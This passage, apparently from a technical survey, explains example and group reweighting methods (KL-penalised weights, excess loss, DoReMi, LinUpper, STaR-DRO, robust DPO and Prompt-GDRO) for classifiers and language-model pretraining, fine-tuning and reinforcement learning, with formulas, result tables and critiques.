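| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

The difference was larger when only the minority groups had wrong labels. With 60% of the minority groups' labels flipped, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 7.5% for KNN-RAD and 78.3% for POTER.

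These are strong results, but the method gets its information from a validation set whose labels and groups were correct. The KL penalty only controls how sharply the weights follow the scores. Jo and colleagues note that the method depends on a representative validation set and that handling a group missing from it remains an open problem. POTER's weights are fixed and positive, so long training without regularisation could still erase their effect.

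### Choosing the temperature

The temperature has the same units as the loss, so no single value suits every task. Most researchers tune it on validation data, which again requires group labels if the aim is worst-group accuracy. Feoktistov and colleagues searched temperatures from 0.001 to 1 and report that ALSO is not sensitive to the choice. This may be because the weights change too slowly for the penalty to matter. They take roughly $1/(\eta\tau)$ updates to approach their final values, which is between 1,000 and 100 million over the ranges searched. The CIFAR-10 runs had fewer than 16,000 updates, so for most settings the penalty had little time to take effect.

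Fixing the KL limit and solving for the temperature is easier to interpret, because $\rho=\ln(1/\alpha)$ corresponds to the smallest group that the user wants to cover. The temperature then has to be updated as the losses change, and the weights stay uneven however small the losses become. *To Cool or not to Cool?* (2024) also starts from a KL limit, but trains a separate network to predict the temperatures.

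Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, ask the user for an acceptable loss $T$ instead. Training then looks for the model with the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell_i\le T+k\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{for all weights } q.$$

This is the same as requiring $k\ln\sum_i p_ie^{\ell_i/k}\le T$, so $k$ acts as the temperature. For the five losses and a target of 1.5, $k$ is about 1.24. The target has to lie between the average loss and the maximum, here 0.87 and 3.00. An acceptable loss is easier than a temperature to discuss with a doctor or a bank, but the method suits models that can't fit all the training examples. Once an overparameterised model has every training loss below $T$, the condition holds for any positive $k$ and no longer favours one such model over another.

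## Reweighting in language-model training

Most of the results so far concern models that train on the same data repeatedly until they fit it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model usually sees each passage only once because the dataset is so large. It learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it.

Example weights should lose much less of their influence in pretraining, because each step uses text that the model has not yet had a chance to memorise, and the model gets no later pass in which to fit an underweighted passage. The training loss also stays well above zero, so the equivalence theorems do not apply. This protection weakens if upweighting makes the model repeat data; for example, sampling a source ten times as often may take it from one pass to ten.

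Weight can still concentrate on a few examples, because some text is unpredictable. If a passage contains random digits, no model can get the average loss per digit below $\ln 10\approx2.30$. A classifier that trains for many epochs can eventually memorise a wrong label, and the weight then shifts to other examples. In a single pass, the random digits are always new, so their average loss cannot fall below this limit and they can keep attracting weight.

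Weighting individual tokens by their loss can also distort the model's probabilities. Suppose that in some context the next token is A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Average-loss training leads to a probability $a=0.9$ for A. With the KL-penalised objective at a temperature of 1, training instead minimises

$$\frac{0.9}{a}+\frac{0.1}{1-a},$$

which gives $a=0.75$. The rare token has a higher loss and gets more weight, although the model had nothing left to learn about it.

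### Excess loss

One remedy, described earlier for mislabelled images, is to subtract a reference model's loss from the current model's loss. The difference is the excess loss. If both models have a loss of 2.30 on random digits, the excess loss is zero. If the current model has a loss of 1.5 on some computer code and the reference model has a loss of 1.0, the excess loss is 0.5. A rule based on excess loss therefore favours the code, even though the digits have the higher loss. Text that both models already predict almost perfectly also has an excess loss near zero.

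Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used excess loss to choose how much of each kind of text to include in pretraining. Their main dataset, The Pile, has 22 domains, such as web pages, Wikipedia and legal documents. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the dataset's default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with Group DRO, using domains as groups and excess loss in place of loss. Record the average weight of each domain over the whole run.
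3. Draw a new training mixture in those proportions and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

If $L_k$ is the proxy's average loss per token on domain $k$ and $L_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's, the second step aims at

$$\min_\theta\max_g\sum_k g_k\left(L_k(\theta)-L_k^{\text{ref}}\right).$$

In practice, the weight update clips negative excess losses to zero on each token. This slightly reintroduces the problem that subtracting the reference loss removes. If the proxy's loss is 0.2 higher than the reference's on half the tokens and 0.2 lower on the other half, the average excess loss is zero, but the clipped average is 0.1. A domain can therefore gain weight just because the two models' predictions differ. Each update also mixes in 0.1% of a uniform distribution over domains, so no domain's weight can reach zero.

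When the first two steps used models of 280 million parameters, the share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, and the share of biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 10.7% to 0.5%. The effective sample size, calculated over domains instead of examples, fell from 11.7 to 2.6. This strong concentration seems to have done no harm, probably because general web pages are a large and varied domain.

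An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture predicted held-out text better in all 22 domains, including those given less weight. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture, and it reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Finding the weights took 8% as much computation as training the large model. Xie and colleagues suggest that the most and least predictable domains both need few examples, so reducing their share leaves more room for text that also helps the model in other domains.

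They also tested the two parts of the excess loss separately. Weighting domains by the proxy's loss alone favours the hardest text, and weighting by the negative of the reference loss alone favours the easiest. Neither matched the full method, which supports subtracting the reference loss from the proxy's loss, although this comparison used only the small models.

Reweighted training can find better data proportions without producing a better model. The 1-billion-parameter proxy, which trained on weighted losses, predicted text worse in every domain than an ordinary model of the same size. A third model of that size, trained normally on the mixture the proxy had produced, beat the ordinary model in 19 of the 22 domains. Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from weighting losses instead of resampling the data, and a rough calculation supports them. The proxy's batches have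 512 texts, about 23 from each domain, so with weights as uneven as those above, the effective sample size of a batch is only about 60. Texts in a batch drawn from the new mixture have equal weights, so its effective sample size is 512.

Excess loss depends on a good reference model. If the reference model has failed to learn a rare kind of text, its loss on that text is high, so the excess loss is low and the text looks unlearnable. The method could then give too little weight to the group that needs help. Repeating the procedure with a reference model trained on the new mixture may reduce this problem. On a second dataset, with eight domains, the first round gave no clear gain over equal proportions, but the second performed as well as proportions that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

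The results could also change with smaller domains. Xie and colleagues warn that if the domains are very fine-grained, DRO could put all the weight on a small set of worst-case examples. Subtracting a reference loss removes predictable differences in difficulty, but it does not limit how uneven the weights can become.

### Weighting single passages

Weighting passages one at a time in pretraining rules out methods that track each example's past losses, because there are none. Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, therefore set the weights within each batch from the current losses. They rescale the losses to a number $h_i$ between −1 and 1 and compute

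$$s_i=\min(h_i+1,\,1),\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{s_i/r}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/r}}.$$

The temperature $r$ starts high, which keeps the weights nearly equal, and falls during training. Because $s_i$ stops rising halfway up the range, all passages in the upper half get the same weight. The rule, called LinUpper, mostly reduces the weight of easy passages and does little to single out the hardest.

For the five losses used earlier (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 1.00 and 3.00), $r=1$ gives weights of 13%, 13%, 14%, 25% and 35%, and an effective sample size of 4.2. The KL-penalised weights at the same temperature gave the hardest example 77%.

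The design follows from a convergence bound for convex losses. The bound contains the term

$$\delta=\sum_i\left(\frac1n-q_i\right)\left(\ell_i-\ell_i^*\right),$$

where $\ell_i^*$ is the lowest possible loss on example $i$. Moving weight from examples with small gaps to examples with large ones makes $\delta$ negative and the bound tighter. The proof requires that no weight exceed $2/n$, twice the equal weight. Without any other restriction, the best choice under that cap gives $2/n$ to the half of the examples with the largest gaps and nothing to the rest, which is CVaR with $\alpha=0.5$ applied to the gaps. Sow and colleagues report that discarding half the data in this way works poorly, so they add a KL penalty.

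The theory does not fully fit pretraining. It assumes interpolation, meaning that a single model reaches the lowest loss on every example at once. It also only lowers an upper bound, which does not prove that training is faster. Finally, the theorem uses the gap $\ell_i-\ell_i^*$, a kind of excess loss, whereas the method uses the loss itself. Random digits have a high loss but a gap close to zero, so the theorem gives no reason to upweight them.

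Sow and colleagues trained three small models on text from seven domains, and two larger ones on 100 billion and 175 billion tokens of web text. In the table, lower scores are better in the first three rows and higher scores are better in the last two. They label the first three scores as perplexities, a measure of prediction error, but from their size the scores appear to be logarithms of perplexity.

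| Model size | Measure | Equal weights | LinUpper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 million | Mean log-perplexity over 7 domains | 3.32 | 3.30 |
| 210 million | Mean log-perplexity over 7 domains | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| 300 million | Mean log-perplexity over 7 domains | 3.13 | 3.10 |
| 1.4 billion | Average score on 19 tasks | 46.56% | 47.55% |
| 7 billion | Average score on 19 tasks | 49.79% | 51.14% |

LinUpper raised the average score at every model size, though only slightly. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did better with LinUpper on 11 of the 19 tasks, about what chance would give. The 7-billion-parameter model did better on 14, and chance would produce at least that many wins about 3% of the time. LinUpper also added half a point to the average score of a 300-million-parameter model trained on DoReMi's mixture, so weighting passages may help even when domains are already weighted.

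LinUpper did worse on computer code at all three sizes, by 0.05 or 0.06, which the averages don't show. Code had the lowest loss of the seven domains. LinUpper's gains were largest on web pages and books, where the loss was highest. In effect, the rule moved weight from code to prose. A model can have low loss on code and still have much to learn about it, so a rule based on excess loss might have avoided doing worse on code.

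Two other rules, one favouring passages of middling loss and the other favouring both extremes, had worse average log-perplexity than equal weights at every size. Since reducing the weight of high-loss passages did not help, most of them were probably learnable. Sow and colleagues suggest that the rule favouring middling losses could still be useful on noisier data. Their tests are weak evidence about robustness for small groups because they measured general performance.

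### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a particular task, often with several passes over a small dataset. This makes interpolation possible again, and a rare group may have only a few dozen examples.

*STaR-DRO* studies such a case. The training data are 1,268 sentences from messages between patients and clinicians at a US hospital system. The model must label each relevant phrase with one of nine communication codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and with a more specific sub-code. The two most common codes account for more than 65% of the labels, and the two rarest for less than 4%. The nine codes are the groups for reweighting.

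The table gives F1 scores for the codes after three epochs of fine-tuning Llama models, a family of openly available language models.

| Model size | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 |
| 3 billion | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 |
| 8 billion | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 |
| 70 billion | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 |

Group DRO lowered the F1 score by 1.91 points on average in the three smaller models, but raised it by 0.78 in the largest. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the F1 score fell by 2.11 points even though Group DRO reduced the average validation loss over the nine groups from 0.328 to 0.301. The loss covers every token of the answer, including punctuation and copied text, so it can fall without the labels improving.

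After ordinary fine-tuning, the rare codes also had lower average loss than the common ones. Groups with fewer than 50 annotations averaged 0.313, and those with at least 100 averaged 0.358. A rule that weights groups by their loss can therefore give rare groups too little weight if the goal is to improve performance on them.

STaR-DRO is a variant of Group DRO that first replaces each group's loss in the current batch with a moving average, because a batch of three sentences provides little information about nine groups. It then divides these averages by their mean over the groups in the batch, so that the weights depend only on relative difficulty. As with CVaR, the weights can stay unequal when all the losses shrink together.

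Next it updates a set of adversarial weights using Tsallis entropy, which can set a group's weight to exactly zero. These weights do not multiply the losses directly. If $g_k$ is the adversarial weight of group $k$ and there are $G$ groups, the multiplier is

$$m_k=1+(U-1)\left(\frac{\max(Gg_k-1,\,0)}{G-1}\right)^{\gamma},$$

with $U$ between 10 and 30 and $\gamma=0.75$. A group with an equal share or less has a multiplier of 1, even if its adversarial weight is zero. A group with all the adversarial weight has a multiplier of $U$. With nine equally large groups and $U=10$, the hardest group can therefore get at most 56% of the training weight, whereas Group DRO could give it everything.

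In the 3-billion-parameter model, the limited multiplier seems to be the most important part of the method. The full method scored 1.13 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. Without the moving average, it scored only 0.07 points higher, and without the multiplier, it scored 0.55 points lower. Reweighting starts in the second epoch, after the model has had time to learn the easy patterns. Group DRO followed the same schedule in this comparison, so the delayed start doesn't explain the difference between the two methods.

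According to the paper's text, scores improved at all four model sizes, but the 1-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on codes than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Gains of about one point are close to the standard error expected for a score near 78% on the 1,933 test sentences, though comparing models on the same sentences reduces that error somewhat.

It is unclear whether interpolation contributed to Group DRO's failure here, because training a small set of added parameters for three epochs may not be enough to fit every label. Raising the penalty on large parameters tenfold lowered STaR-DRO's validation loss in all nine groups and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from about 0.12 to 0.08. This fits the earlier finding that Group DRO needs strong regularisation, but the stronger penalty might also have helped ordinary fine-tuning.

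### Preference data

Developers also fine-tune models on pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with a logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where

$$m=\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right).$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the other answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the current model's probability of an answer given the prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the model before this stage. As in classification, the loss falls towards zero as $m$ grows without limit. The example weights could therefore stop influencing a model that ranks every training pair correctly if training went on long enough, although developers often train for only about one epoch.

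Several robust versions of DPO already exist. Some guard against shifts in the whole set of preferences, others against wrong labels, and one applies Group DRO to known groups. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine protection against changes in the mix of groups, in the wording of prompts and in the preferences themselves. For the last of these, they suppose that up to a fraction $\rho$ of the preference labels for a pair could be reversed. The worst-case loss is then

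$$\ln(1+e^{-m})+\rho\max(m,0).$$

For $\rho$ between 0 and 0.5, this loss has its minimum at $m=\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ instead of at infinity. With $\rho=0.05$, the minimum is at $m\approx 2.9$, so a wrongly labelled pair can no longer push the model towards unlimited confidence.

Group weights can lose their effect even when the loss has a finite target. If the model can reach the target on every pair, doing so minimises the total loss under any positive weights, just as fitting every example exactly does with squared loss.

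Jian and Yang tested each kind of protection separately on models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. They divided the data into six groups by clustering and changed the groups' proportions at test time. Reweighting the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 76.8% in the smaller model and left it at 83.4% in the larger. Slightly altering the numerical representations of the prompts during training, without reweighting the groups, raised the smaller model's worst-group accuracy to 80.4%. Clusters of similar text may not match the groups on which DPO fails, so these results are only weak evidence against reweighting with better groups. They are consistent with the earlier finding that whether group methods work can depend on the choice of groups.

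### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and compares them. If answer $j$ has reward $r_j$, its advantage is

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

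*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* adds group weights to GRPO. Its method, Prompt-GDRO, sorts problems into ten bins by recent pass@8, the share of trials in which at least one of eight answers is correct, and multiplies each problem's advantages by a weight for its bin. The method needs no group labels because the bins are based on pass@8, and problems move between bins as the model improves. The researchers trained open Qwen3 models on about 14,100 problems.

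| Model size | GRPO, pass@8 | Prompt-GDRO, pass@8 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74% | 55.68% | 9.74% |
| 4 billion | 56.31% | 63.70% | 13.13% |
| 8 billion | 62.04% | 67.60% | 8.96% |

The absolute gains are between 4.9 and 7.4 points. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which can overstate the performance of a method whose results fluctuate more.

The paper describes the weights as approximately maximising the weighted average of the bin losses plus an entropy bonus, which gives the exponential weights described earlier, with temperature $1/\eta$. The resulting objective exceeds the highest bin loss by at most $(\ln B)/\eta$ for $B$ bins. With ten bins and the $\eta$ of 0.65 used in training, that limit is 3.5, which is too loose to be informative about the worst bin unless the losses differ by several units.

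It is also doubtful that the loss in this objective measures difficulty. The advantages for each problem average to zero by construction, so when the model has just sampled its answers, the loss as printed is zero for every problem, hard or easy, apart from a small penalty for moving away from the original model. The loss changes as the model is updated on the batch, but this change does not directly measure failure. The code may use a different signal.

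The paper is inconsistent about which bins are hardest. It defines bin 0 as problems with a pass@8 below 10%, which makes it the hardest, but some figure captions describe the highest bins as the hardest. Early in training, the measured weights were skewed towards higher bins relative to the data, so they favoured problems the model could already sometimes solve. Later, in the largest model, they slightly favoured harder problems. The weights may partly follow how rare each bin is, because the method divides a bin's loss by its share of the batch, and high bins are rare early in training while low bins are rare later.

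This doesn't necessarily make the weights bad. The paper reports that they concentrate on bins 6 to 8, where pass@8 is between 60% and 90%. If the eight answers are independent, each one has only about an 11% to 25% chance of being correct. These problems are still difficult, but the model solves them often enough to learn from them.

Extra weight does nothing for problems that the model never solves. If all four answers in a training group are wrong, they have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and stays zero when multiplied by a larger weight. The same happens if all four are right. The chance that four answers include a correct one is at most about 5% for a problem in bin 0, compared with 37% to 68% for problems in bins 6 to 8.

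Unsolvable problems are therefore less harmful here than wrong labels are in supervised training, where a large loss produces a large gradient. A problem with a wrong answer key usually has no effect on the model. But if one of four answers happens to match the wrong key, its advantage is 1.73, and a high bin weight would amplify the mistake.

Sampling more answers can help where weighting cannot. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 3.9% with four samples and 11.4% with twelve. A second method in the paper, Rollout-GDRO, samples between two and twelve answers per problem while keeping the average at four. Without reweighting the problems, it gave relative pass@8 gains of 10.64%, 10.59% and 9.20% at the three model sizes, similar to the gains from Prompt-GDRO.

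The clearest evidence about weight concentration comes from a smaller test on MATH, a set of competition problems. A model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 33.9% of the worst group's problems on the first attempt. A version of Group DRO raised this to 37.7%, but its weight collapsed onto about 12 groups. Prompt-GDRO, which smooths the losses over time, kept its weight spread over about 24 groups and reached 39.6%. This suggests that steadier weights help, although the two weighted methods differ by less than two percentage points.
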